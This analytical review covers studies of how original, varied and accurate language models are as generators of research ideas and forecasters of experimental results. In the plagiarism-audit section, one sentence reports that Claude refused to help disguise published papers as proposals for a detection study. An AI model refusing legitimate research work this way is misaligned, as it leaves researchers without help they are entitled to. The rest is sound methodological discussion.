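| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Human ideas kept their scores on everything except the overall rating, which fell by 0.63. Model ideas lost 1.05 points on novelty, 1.76 on excitement, 1.88 on effectiveness and 1.98 overall. The difference between the changes in human and model scores was significant on all four measures, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.025.

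The ranking also reversed, with the model's ideas leading on all four measures before the experiments and trailing on all four afterwards. The evidence for this reversal, which people often cite as the main result, is weaker than the evidence for the fall. Treating each review as a data point puts human ideas significantly ahead on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, but not on novelty. Counting each idea once, which is the safer method, leaves no significant differences. The study supports the conclusion that the model's lead disappeared, but not that human ideas were better.

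Part of the fall may be due to chance. In the full first study, the model's ideas led on expected effectiveness by only about 0.4 points, which was not significant. Among the 43 ideas that people carried out, they led by 1.17 points, so the draw happened to favour high-scoring model ideas, low-scoring human ideas, or both. Because reviewers agreed so little, some of this extra lead would probably have disappeared with a new panel, even if nobody had run an experiment. This could explain up to 0.8 of the 1.83-point difference between how far the effectiveness scores of model and human ideas fell. It can't explain the fall in novelty, because the model's lead on novelty was about the same in the 43 ideas as in the full set.

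### Was the novelty overrated, or did the ideas change?

The novelty ratings may have fallen because the first panel saw only a plan and overrated the model's ideas, or because the participants changed the ideas while carrying them out, so that the second panel judged less novel versions.

Si and colleagues tested the second reading by logging every change. Human ideas had 2.9 changes on average and model ideas 3.1, all of them to the experiments, such as which datasets or models to use. Some were unavoidable. In one case, the model had proposed a dataset that doesn't exist. Reviewers also compared each paper with the original plan and rated the two groups almost equally for faithfulness, with 6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for model ideas.

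One kind of change affected only the model's ideas. Six of them had called for people, often native speakers or other experts, to assess the results, and the participants used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In one project on adapting answers to different cultures, a reviewer of the plan had named the work with native speakers as a possible major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained about its absence. But when the team left out all six projects, the model's ideas still lost 1.11 points on novelty, significantly more than the human ideas lost. Changes during execution therefore explain little of the result.

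The reviewers' comments fit the first reading better. The first panel often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. The second panel saw results, and almost all of its reviews discussed them. One reviewer marked down a model-generated idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did little better than asking a model to be empathetic. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements, which had rarely come up at the planning stage.

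Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, report a similar problem with 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained a version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs. Letting the judge look up related papers did not prevent this.

All this explains why the effectiveness scores fell, but it doesn't fully explain why the novelty scores did, since a method that fails can still be new. The second panel may have noticed similarities to earlier work that were hard to see in a plan, which would mean that the first panel had overrated the ideas. Or disappointing results may have lowered the reviewers' opinion of everything about a project. The data give some support to this second explanation, because changes in an idea's novelty score correlated more strongly with changes in its overall score (0.81)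 than with changes in its effectiveness score (0.43). If it is correct, the later novelty scores are too low, and the earlier ones may have been about right. Asking reviewers to judge the finished papers with the results removed would help settle this.

The novelty scores before and after were also almost unrelated within each group, with a correlation of −0.02 for model ideas and −0.08 for human ones. Correlations from about 20 ideas are very imprecise, so the study may have missed a modest relationship. Still, the first panel's scores did little to predict the second's, so the studies can compare groups of ideas but are poor at identifying which individual ideas are original.

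### Evidence from newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated either study with a current model. Several later studies on related questions have conflicting results.

Some studies can be set aside because they use language models as judges. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that model judges consistently rated research questions written by models as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, found a similar bias when they compared one-page plans by humans and models for eight physics projects. Four human reviewers gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and those by three models from 2024 and 2025 an average of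 3.51. Two newer models, working as reviewers, scored the models' plans about a point higher than the human ones. Experts had supplied the title, background and goal of every project, so the human reviewers' nearly equal scores are evidence that models can plan, but not that they have original ideas.

In a newer study, *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models access to research published up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. They then compared the proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. In a blind review, experts rated the proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. Proposals whose ideas did not appear in any of the human papers did worst.

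This last result weakens the case against the thesis, because it suggests that models' more unusual ideas tend to be weaker. But the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, since a published idea has usually survived months of testing and revision, and the models could not run experiments. Several of the models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, are also small, cheap versions rather than their developers' best. With such a strong human baseline, this study can't show how far models are behind researchers. The first study had the opposite problem, because its human baseline was too weak to show that models surpass researchers.

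In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* reports that human papers scored 2.23 standard deviations higher than AI-generated ones on ideas and 0.90 higher on execution. The first panel in natural language processing found the opposite, although the economics study measured the quality of ideas and not just their novelty.

Two other studies tested whether models' ideas work instead of asking reviewers to rate them. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), models proposed ways to improve the training of other models, and software carried out the ideas. The best of 50 ideas from Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model, beat the standard method on both tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) also compared models with humans. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train models out of faults such as deception and flattery. For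 the same purpose, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose one idea. On average, the agents' methods overtook the best human ideas after six hours, but the agents could test and improve their methods during that time, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after submitting them. These results show that models can find methods that work, but not that the methods were original.

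### Do the two studies refute the single-output version?

A counterexample to the single-output version of the thesis has to be both unusual and good. The two studies provide fair evidence that a model's research ideas can be unusual. The first panel rated them as more novel than specialists' ideas, and the second found no significant difference. If the thesis were true, the model should have scored clearly lower both times, so even a tie counts against it. Defenders can still reply that the standard was low, because an average of 4.73 on the second panel's scale corresponds to an idea that differs only incrementally from earlier work.

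There is much less evidence that the ideas were good. Once carried out, the model's projects averaged 3.41 overall, on a scale where 3 is a clear rejection from a major conference and 6 is just above the line for acceptance. The human projects averaged 3.97, so most of them would have been rejected too. A low average doesn't rule out one excellent idea among the 24, which would be enough to show that a model can produce one, but neither study reports one. Si and colleagues published five randomly chosen model projects in full, and the best of them averaged 5.0, just short of acceptance.

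The two studies make the single-output version of the claim less plausible but do not refute it. They count most strongly against the common belief that a model asked for a new idea can only return a familiar one. Refuting the claim would require a specific, unusual idea that clearly works, and reviewers who agree only 56 per cent of the time cannot reliably identify one.

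## How original and how varied model-generated research ideas are as a set

A research idea can look new to a reviewer who hasn't read the paper that already contains it. Reviewers who score one proposal at a time are likely to miss such overlap, as well as similarities between proposals. Other researchers have therefore searched the literature for earlier versions of models' ideas and compared large numbers of the ideas with one another.

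### Searching for earlier versions

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 specialists in natural language processing to presume that model-written research proposals were plagiarised and to look for the sources. They told the specialists to be suspicious of models' ability to produce novel research and disclosed the study's hypothesis that the proposals contained significant plagiarism.

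The specialists checked 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them with Si and colleagues' program, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of 12 topics the specialists knew well, Gupta and Pruthi produced five proposals and the specialists picked three. Another four documents were examples Si and colleagues had published from their own study. The remaining ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Only papers available by April 2024, Claude's knowledge cutoff, counted as sources.

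Each document received a score from 1 to 5. Gupta and Pruthi counted a 4 or a 5 as plagiarism and emailed the authors of the supposed source papers to ask whether they agreed. These are the scores after the authors' corrections:

| Score | Meaning | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 |
| 4 | Much of the method mixes two or three earlier papers without credit | 9 |
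| 3 | The method resembles existing ones, with no exact match | 16 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance, mostly new | 14 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 |

Source authors confirmed 12 of the 18 documents with a score of 4 or 5, which is 24 per cent of all the documents. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors for the other six, and including those raises the share to 36 per cent.

One of the confirmed copies, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was among Si and colleagues' four examples. It proposes a way to estimate how unsure a model is of its answers. The proposal follows *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and two co-authors, but uses different terms. For example, it calls the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of the strength of each link in a network, a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the original study, who were judging novelty rather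 than looking for sources, missed the match.

The published counts imply that the specialists originally alleged copying in 24 documents. Source authors responded about 18 of these and lowered the scores of six to a 3 or a 2, so they did not confirm a third of the allegations they checked. The source authors weren't neutral either, since researchers may be quick to see their own work in someone else's.

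The true rate could be higher or lower than 24 per cent. The specialists had limited time and may have missed some sources, but they could also choose which three proposals to check, and might well have picked ones that seemed familiar because they were looking for plagiarism. A bigger problem is that nobody searched human proposals in the same way. Doctoral students also reinvent published methods, and without a figure for them the audit can't show that the model copies more than people do.

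Even so, the audit weakens the model's lead in the first blind study. If a quarter of the model's ideas were copies, and the reviewers had noticed and given each a 2 for novelty, the model's average would have fallen from 5.64 to about 4.7, slightly below the human average. The human average would also fall if some human ideas were copies, but nobody knows by how much.

A copied idea can still be uncommon, since a method that appears in one or two recent papers is far from what most sources say. The audit is therefore good evidence that models present old ideas as new, but poor evidence that they produce consensus ideas. This also holds if the model reached the method independently of the earlier paper.

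### Why automatic checks miss the copies

Si and colleagues' program has its own plagiarism check. Claude searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for up to 100 papers related to a proposal, then compares the proposal with the ten most similar. The check removes only about 1 per cent of proposals. All the documents that scored 5 in the audit had passed a check of this kind.

To find out how well such checks work, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. (Claude refused to do this.) They then measured how often each model recognised a proposal as a copy:

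| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| With the source paper supplied | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| With a search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| From memory alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models recognise most copies when given both texts, so the main difficulty is finding the right paper. Gupta and Pruthi also submitted 36 of the disguised proposals to OpenScholar, an academic search system covering 45 million papers, and to Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, but neither detected any of the copying. Turnitin's failure is unsurprising because it looks for matching text and GPT-4o had reworded everything.

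Every proposal in this test was a copy, so the figures don't show how often a detector would flag an original proposal as plagiarism. A program that flagged every proposal would have scored 100 per cent. The searches also ran for five rounds, instead of the ten in Si and colleagues' program. But each disguised proposal came from a single paper, which should make it easier to trace than one that mixes several.

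### Repetition in one model's ideas

Claude wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic for Si and colleagues. Only about 5 per cent remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates, which were ideas whose embeddings were too close to that of an idea already in the pool.

To save money, Gupta and Pruthi ran the same program with 500 ideas per topic, of which 138 were distinct. Their topics differed from those in the 4,000-idea run, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the first 500 attempts produce about 138 distinct ideas and the next 3,500 add only about 60.

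A duplication rate of 95 per cent is high, but nobody appears to have asked a person for 4,000 ideas on one topic for comparison. The rate also depends on how similar two ideas must be for the program to count them as duplicates, and on how many ideas the model generates. Only 72 per cent of Gupta and Pruthi's 500 were duplicates.

Comparing equal numbers of human and model ideas is more informative. For each topic, Gupta and Pruthi took the titles of 100 human papers and of up to 100 model proposals left after removing duplicates. They measured how far each title's embedding lay from the centre of its own group. The average squared distance for the model's titles was 0.76 times the human figure, so a typical distance was about 13 per cent shorter. This gap is much smaller than the duplication rate would suggest.

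Using only the words in a title, a simple program could also distinguish the model's titles from the human ones 94 per cent of the time. This may reflect how Claude phrases titles more than the range of its ideas.

### Ideas from the same reading list

Chen, Zhao and Cohan made a much larger comparison in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026). They started from 11,683 papers, about half from three machine learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, which covers all the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model summarised the central idea as a motivation (the gap that makes the work worth doing) and a method, and picked out about six earlier papers that seemed to have shaped the idea. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, and each proposed one new idea in the same format.

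GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted every idea into one of seven kinds of motivation and one of seven kinds of method. The motivations included an unexplained finding, a lack of evidence, a high cost, and what Chen and colleagues call a bridge opportunity, meaning that separate lines of research ought to be connected. Bridge opportunities motivated 12.1 per cent of the human ideas and 47.1 to 64.2 per cent of the model ideas, depending on the model. The method combined or unified existing work in 5.1 per cent of the human ideas and 22.5 to 38.7 per cent of the model ideas.

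Chen and colleagues used two main measures to compare the full sets. Normalised entropy measures how evenly a source spreads its ideas over the categories. It is 1 if every category gets an equal share and 0 if one category gets everything. For *k* categories with shares *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, it is

−(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

Total variation distance is the share of one source's ideas that would have to change category to match another source with shares *q*₁ to *q*ₖ:

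½ (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + … + |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|)

Suppose there are four categories. People put 25 per cent of their ideas in each, while a model puts 70 per cent in the first and 10 per cent in each of the others. The human entropy is 1 and the model's is about 0.68. The total variation distance between them is ½ (0.45 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.45, so 45 of every 100 model ideas would have to change category to match the human distribution. A second model that put 70 per cent in the second category and 10 per cent in each of the others would be equally narrow, with an entropy of about 0.68, but its distance from the first model would be 0.60.

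These are the results for people and five of the nine models, with each distance measured from the human papers:

| | Motivation, entropy | Motivation, distance | Method, entropy | Method, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.926 | – | 0.920 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.737 | 0.351 | 0.879 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.758 | 0.348 | 0.874 | 0.227 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.642 | 0.436 | 0.828 | 0.258 |
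| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.568 | 0.512 | 0.814 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.658 | 0.382 | 0.734 | 0.368 |

All nine models had a narrower range than the human papers on both counts, and the gap was wider for motivations. Bridge opportunities account for nearly all of the distance in motivations. For example, they made up 49.7 per cent of Qwen3-8B's ideas, 37.6 points above the human share, and Qwen3-8B's total distance was 38.2 points.

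The set-up pushes models towards this category. The prompt describes the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas from existing literature", gives it about six papers and asks for one coherent idea, so connecting the papers is the obvious response. The human researchers had no such list, because Chen and colleagues started with the finished idea and then identified the papers behind it. Chen and colleagues report that other prompts produced the same preference, but those prompts still included the list of papers.

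As in the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, the human ideas came from published papers, so they had been through much more selection than the models' ideas. Each model gave one idea per reading list, and nobody removed the weak ones. If reviewers tend to reject papers that only combine two existing methods, the 12.1 per cent figure understates how often researchers think of such combinations. A fairer test would give researchers the same six abstracts and an afternoon to come up with an idea.

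GPT-5.4-mini's labels are less reliable than their agreement with human checks suggests. Two of the study's authors checked the labels for 150 papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods. But both could see the model's labels while judging them, and they had used the same papers to refine the categories.

Some of the other evidence doesn't depend on the categories. GPT-5.4-mini summarized each idea from people, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek V4 Flash in one sentence, and a program picked out the main verb. "Integrate" was the main verb for 34.2 per cent of the model ideas and 2.35 per cent of the human ones; for "replace", the figures were 0.92 and 9.13 per cent. When the two models worked from the same reading list, their ideas had an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.72 between the human idea and Qwen's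 and 0.78 between the human idea and DeepSeek's.

Extended reasoning made the bias stronger, raising the share of bridge opportunities from 49.7 to 71.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2 to 59.1 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. This may be because models that reason longer follow the prompt's hint about synthesis more closely. Both models also moved further from the human distribution when they worked from their own summaries of the full papers rather than from the abstracts.

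A narrow set can still contain specific ideas. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas slightly more specific than the human ideas (2.60 against 2.56 out of 3) and less formulaic (0.37 against 0.48). Yet more than a third of Claude's ideas would need a different category of motivation for the set to match the human spread.

These results support the diversity version of the thesis, though the size of the gap is uncertain. They don't support the broader idea that models return the typical human answer. Bridge opportunities are the most common motivation in the models' ideas, but they account for only 12.1 per cent of human papers. That is below the 14.3 per cent average across the seven categories, so they can't be the most common motivation in human papers.

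### Agents that choose their own questions

Newer models also tend to converge when they have more freedom. *rTaste* (2026) tested agents built on models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent was given one paper as inspiration for novel research and chose its own question for a small experiment. Reviewers judged that 66 per cent of the experiments built on the paper, 24 per cent checked one of its claims and 5 per cent opened a direction that the paper only suggested.

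One of the papers presented a faster way for models to generate text, with an argument in the appendix that the method was correct. The four larger models, each tested in two conditions, all began by writing the same check of that argument. The models clearly converged, but a careful researcher might also start with that check.

In a larger experiment from 19 August to 12 November 2026, 936 agents in 35 laboratories published 936 studies, many of them about language models. People chose the broad themes and budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses, designed the experiments and criticised each other's work. Times Higher Education reported that 20 per cent of the agents' studies introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89 per cent of human papers.

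According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, two AI judges compared 202 of the papers written by AI agents with similar human preprints, without knowing which were which. They gave the agents' papers 7.05 out of 10 for novelty and the human preprints 7.45. The agents' papers scored higher on experimental rigour, with 9.02 against 7.00.

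It is unclear from the press coverage how the researchers decided what counted as genuinely new. The figure of 89 per cent seems generous even for human preprints, since many of them make small improvements to existing methods. If the standard was lenient, the agents' 20 per cent looks worse in comparison and is also weaker evidence that those studies were original.

The agents covered a similar range of topics to the human papers, though people had chosen the themes. Within those themes, the agents' work clustered around small, freely available models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Limited budgets may explain part of this, since small models are cheap to run. The agents also reported negative findings as often as positive ones, and a report of a failed experiment doesn't have to introduce a new concept. Human researchers can choose which of their projects to turn into a preprint.

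Even with these handicaps, one study in five is a lot for systems described as only able to repeat what most sources say. But people still had to sort through the agents' papers to find the results worth attention.

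## Forecasting the results of behavioural and economic experiments

Experts often disagree about whether a research idea is original, but an experiment's result shows whether a forecast of it was right. Forecasts of results that appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff can therefore help test the belief version of the claim, that models cannot be right where expert consensus is wrong.

### GPT-4 in the role of survey respondents

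In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a typical experiment, people read one of several messages and then answer a question. The effect of a message is how far it shifts the average answer.

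Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the experimental materials, the answer scale and the profile of an invented American, and GPT-4 estimated how that person would answer. The profiles covered age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a report in the German newspaper taz. The researchers then calculated the predicted effects by comparing the simulated answers across messages, rather than asking GPT-4 to predict the effects directly.

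The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by the same team (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects, and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. If GPT-4 had merely been recalling published results, it should have done worse on those studies. The *Nature* version also reports high correlations for studies not published or posted by the cutoff, and for several models with freely available weights.

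In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked 119 experts, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the real effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. All the effects came from one experiment, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.89 means little. In a second study, volunteers from a university pool forecast more accurately when they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4.

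### The right order but the wrong size

GPT-4 ranked the effects well but overestimated their size. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that GPT-4's estimates were around twice as large as the real effects.

Correlation is unaffected when a model overstates every effect by the same factor. Suppose three messages shift opinion by 5, 2 and 1 points, and a model predicts 10, 4 and 2. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the model's errors are 5, 2 and 1 points, as large as if it had predicted no effect for any message.

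With a correlation below 1, the result can be even worse. Take the variance of the real effects as 1, and suppose that a model gets the average effect right but spreads its forecasts twice as widely as the real effects. With a correlation of 0.85, its mean squared error is

2² + 1² − 2 × 0.85 × 2 × 1 = 1.6

Predicting the average effect every time would give an error of 1. Halving the spread of GPT-4's forecasts reduces their error to 1 + 1 − 1.7 = 0.3. The forecasts are therefore much more useful to researchers who know from past studies how far to shrink them.

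GPT-4 exaggerated the effects, whereas a simple pull towards the middle would have made its predictions too small and too similar. Human forecasters overestimated effects in the same way, taz reports, so GPT-4 didn't correct a common human error.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, with 606 effects. A megastudy compares many treatments, such as different messages encouraging vaccination, within one large experiment. GPT-4's correlations were lower here, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Part of the difficulty therefore probably lies in the megastudies themselves, since treatments with similar effects are harder for anyone to rank.

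### Forecasts from research plans

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested newer models on the more direct task of forecasting the size of an effect from the researchers' own plan for the study. The plans came from two public registries, where researchers describe a study before they know its results. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials, and they covered subjects such as AI tutoring, property tax appeals, HIV medication and school phone bans.

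Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the plans and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, both without access to the finished papers. Most of the resulting 14,103 questions didn't correspond to a number that the researchers later reported. After further checks on whether each question matched its result, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The models answered without web access and gave a best estimate and a range.

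Vivalt tested each model only on papers that appeared after its knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff was 30 April 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. Results could still have leaked before the cutoff, because economists often present them months before releasing a paper. Vivalt therefore searched seminar abstracts, slides, authors' websites and news coverage, and dropped every paper with signs of earlier disclosure. The models also had to report any result they remembered. They reported none from the remaining papers but recognised some from the dropped papers, so this check catches at least some leaks.

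In another check, Vivalt assumed that some leaks had gone unnoticed. A model that had been exposed to a paper's results should forecast them unusually accurately, so Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the model had forecast best. The models still did better than the mean of the other papers.

Some of the plans included results from small pilot studies, which could have made forecasting easier. Three papers with such plans supplied 611 of Astra's 862 questions. Vivalt's main accuracy measure weights each paper equally, so these three could not dominate it, and leaving them out barely changed Astra's advantage.

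Economists measure effects in many units, so Vivalt converted them to standard deviations. On an exam with a standard deviation of 100 points, an effect of 0.05 is 5 points. Astra's median error was 0.053, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that forecasts each paper's effects using the mean effect in the other papers. The gap in average error was smaller, with 0.098 for Astra and 0.122 for the benchmark.

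The table shows mean squared errors for papers released since May 2026. The right-hand column removes the error due to chance in the studies' own samples, which even a perfect forecaster of the true effects could not have predicted. Vivalt could calculate this adjusted figure for 19 of the papers.

| | Mean squared error | Without sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
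| Mean of the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

With sampling error removed, Astra's figure is less than half the figure for the mean of the other papers. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the reported result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7 and 82.9 per cent of the time, and for GPT-5.1 they did so 65.3 per cent of the time.

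Neither benchmark in the table uses any information about the study being forecast. For example, the mean of the other papers gives the same forecast for a school phone ban's effect on phone use as for its effect on exam results, although anyone who has read the research plan can guess that phone use will change more. The comparison therefore shows that the models can extract useful information from a research plan. It doesn't show that they can do so better than an economist, because neither benchmark is a human forecaster answering the same questions.

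Vivalt adds a tougher benchmark based on older trials. It predicts a programme's effect, such as that of cash transfers on school enrolment, from other studies of the same programme and outcome. Its median error was 0.093, and its mean squared error was 0.095, over four times Astra's. But the older trials had larger effects, so there was more room for error. After Vivalt rescaled them to match the papers released since May, the benchmark's mean squared error fell to 0.035. Astra's was still lower, but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.12). This benchmark doesn't include human forecasts either.

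### Why an accurate forecast can still be the consensus

Even if a model clearly outperformed individual experts, that would not refute the belief version. Averaging people's forecasts cancels much of their individual error, so a model that had learned the average expert opinion would forecast better than most experts.

Suppose that each expert's forecast is the true effect, plus a bias *b* that all the experts share, plus an individual error. The individual errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of *σ*. The expected squared error of the average of *n* forecasts is then

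*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

Suppose experts share a bias of 0.3 and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single expert has a mean squared error of 0.09 + 1 = 1.09. The average of ten experts has a mean squared error of 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19, less than a fifth as much. Adding more experts reduces only the second term, so the error never falls below 0.09.

A model that had learned exactly what the experts collectively believe, with no individual error of its own, would score 0.09, better than the pooled forecast of ten experts. If individual errors follow a bell curve, it would also come closer to the truth than any given expert on about 77 per cent of questions. But it would contain no information beyond what the experts collectively know, and it would have their shared bias on every question. If a treatment's true effect were −0.1, the experts' shared view would be +0.2, and the model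 would also forecast that the harmful treatment helps.

GPT-4's forecasts look much like a human consensus. They were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts and, like people's, tended to overestimate effects. Lippert and colleagues' finding that a chatbot helps individual forecasters is also consistent with this, since individuals usually improve when they move towards the average of a crowd.

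Shared bias among human forecasters is well documented. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects posted on a public forecasting platform between 2020 and 2024. The average forecast predicted the results quite well but tended to be too high. Academics shared this bias too, since they were only slightly more accurate than other people and expertise in the field didn't help.

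Models also share errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the forecasting errors of three models and concluded that they behave like one noisy source, not three independent ones. This limits the gain from averaging several models. If ten models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the variance only to 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82. With independent errors, it would fall to 0.1. Asking the same model again also helps little. When Vivalt put the same questions to GPT-6 Astra a second time, the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.99.

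Spiro then compared the models' biases across categories of questions with those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.87 for human forecasts made before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 for later ones. The first figure suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing, but the second weakens that evidence, because human biases are unlikely to have changed so completely in a few years and correlations across only a few categories can swing widely.

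Some findings suggest that models add something to the consensus. Bickley points out that in the *Nature* study, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so GPT-4 can't simply have been reproducing the forecasts of the people in the study. However, the combination could have been more accurate just because it cancelled more noise. In the example with ten experts, suppose a model's forecast is the experts' shared view plus an independent error with a variance of 0.1. The model and the panel would each have a mean squared error of 0.19. Averaging their forecasts would reduce the error to 0.14 by halving the noise from 0.1 to 0.05, but the 0.09 from the shared bias would remain.

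The newer models' estimates of effect size are more promising. For GPT-6 Astra, the line of best fit between forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal, so it showed no sign of GPT-4's twofold exaggeration. If economists would have overestimated the same effects, Astra avoided an error that they share, but we can't know this without human forecasts for those studies. The tendency to overestimate is also a published finding, so a model could have learned from experts to allow for it.

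### Results that surprised the experts

A decisive test of the belief version would use results that the experts got wrong. Researchers would record a panel's pooled forecast before each experiment, then select the results furthest from it. If the thesis is right, a model should miss these results by about as much as the panel did. If the model's forecasts are consistently closer to the truth, they contain information that the expert consensus lacks.

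The comparison has to allow for regression to the mean. A panel's worst misses are due partly to its shared bias and partly to bad luck in who was on the panel. Suppose the shared bias varies from question to question around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and individual errors still have a standard deviation of 1. Among the results that a panel of ten overestimated by 1, the shared bias accounts on average for 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47. A second panel of ten equally good experts would therefore overestimate them by only about 0.47, and a model that did no better than that would not be evidence against the thesis. The fair approach is to divide the experts at random, use one half to identify the surprising results and compare the model with the other half.

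Surprising results are also more likely than others to be flukes. A model that correctly expected a small effect would be marked wrong if the experiment happened to find a large one, so the test needs large or repeated experiments. A model that always disagreed with the experts would do well on the results they failed to predict, so the test must also require models to forecast the unsurprising results about as well as the experts do.

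*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) comes close to this test. It gave models 40 policy questions from published research, sorted by how intuitive the answers were. One obvious result is that expanding Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, increases the use of health care. A counter-intuitive one is that fining parents who collect their children late from daycare makes late collection more common.

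The models were right 79.6 per cent of the time. Asking them to reason in writing before answering multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 on the obvious cases. On the counter-intuitive cases, the multiplier was 0.278 times as large, or about 4.8. For a model that was right half the time without written reasoning, these figures would mean an accuracy of about 95 per cent on the obvious cases and 83 per cent on the counter-intuitive ones.

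These results favour the thesis, but they concern popular intuition rather than expert consensus. The study sorted the cases by what people would naively expect, not by experts' earlier forecasts. Because the findings were already published, many experts would have known that the intuitive answer was wrong, and the papers may have been in the models' training data too. Accuracy did not detectably depend on how often a study had been cited. If citations are a fair guide to what was in the training data, the models sometimes gave the intuitive answer despite having been trained on published evidence against it. That is a serious weakness, but it doesn't show whether a model can recognise a mistake that experts share.

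An earlier experiment by Cui and colleagues, summarised in *The AI interviewer*, supports the same conclusion. They repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Interactions are harder to guess from common sense. They are also harder to detect in the original experiments, so some of the findings GPT-4 failed to reproduce may have been false.

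There is also some evidence that research experts find surprising is harder for language models to predict. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) measured models' perplexity on scientific papers, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the words that actually come next. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists called surprising had significantly higher perplexity, on average, than papers they called unsurprising. But perplexity depends on wording as well as findings, so a paper about a new method can have high perplexity because it contains unfamiliar terms, even if its results were expected. A model can also predict a paper's text poorly and still choose the right result when asked directly.

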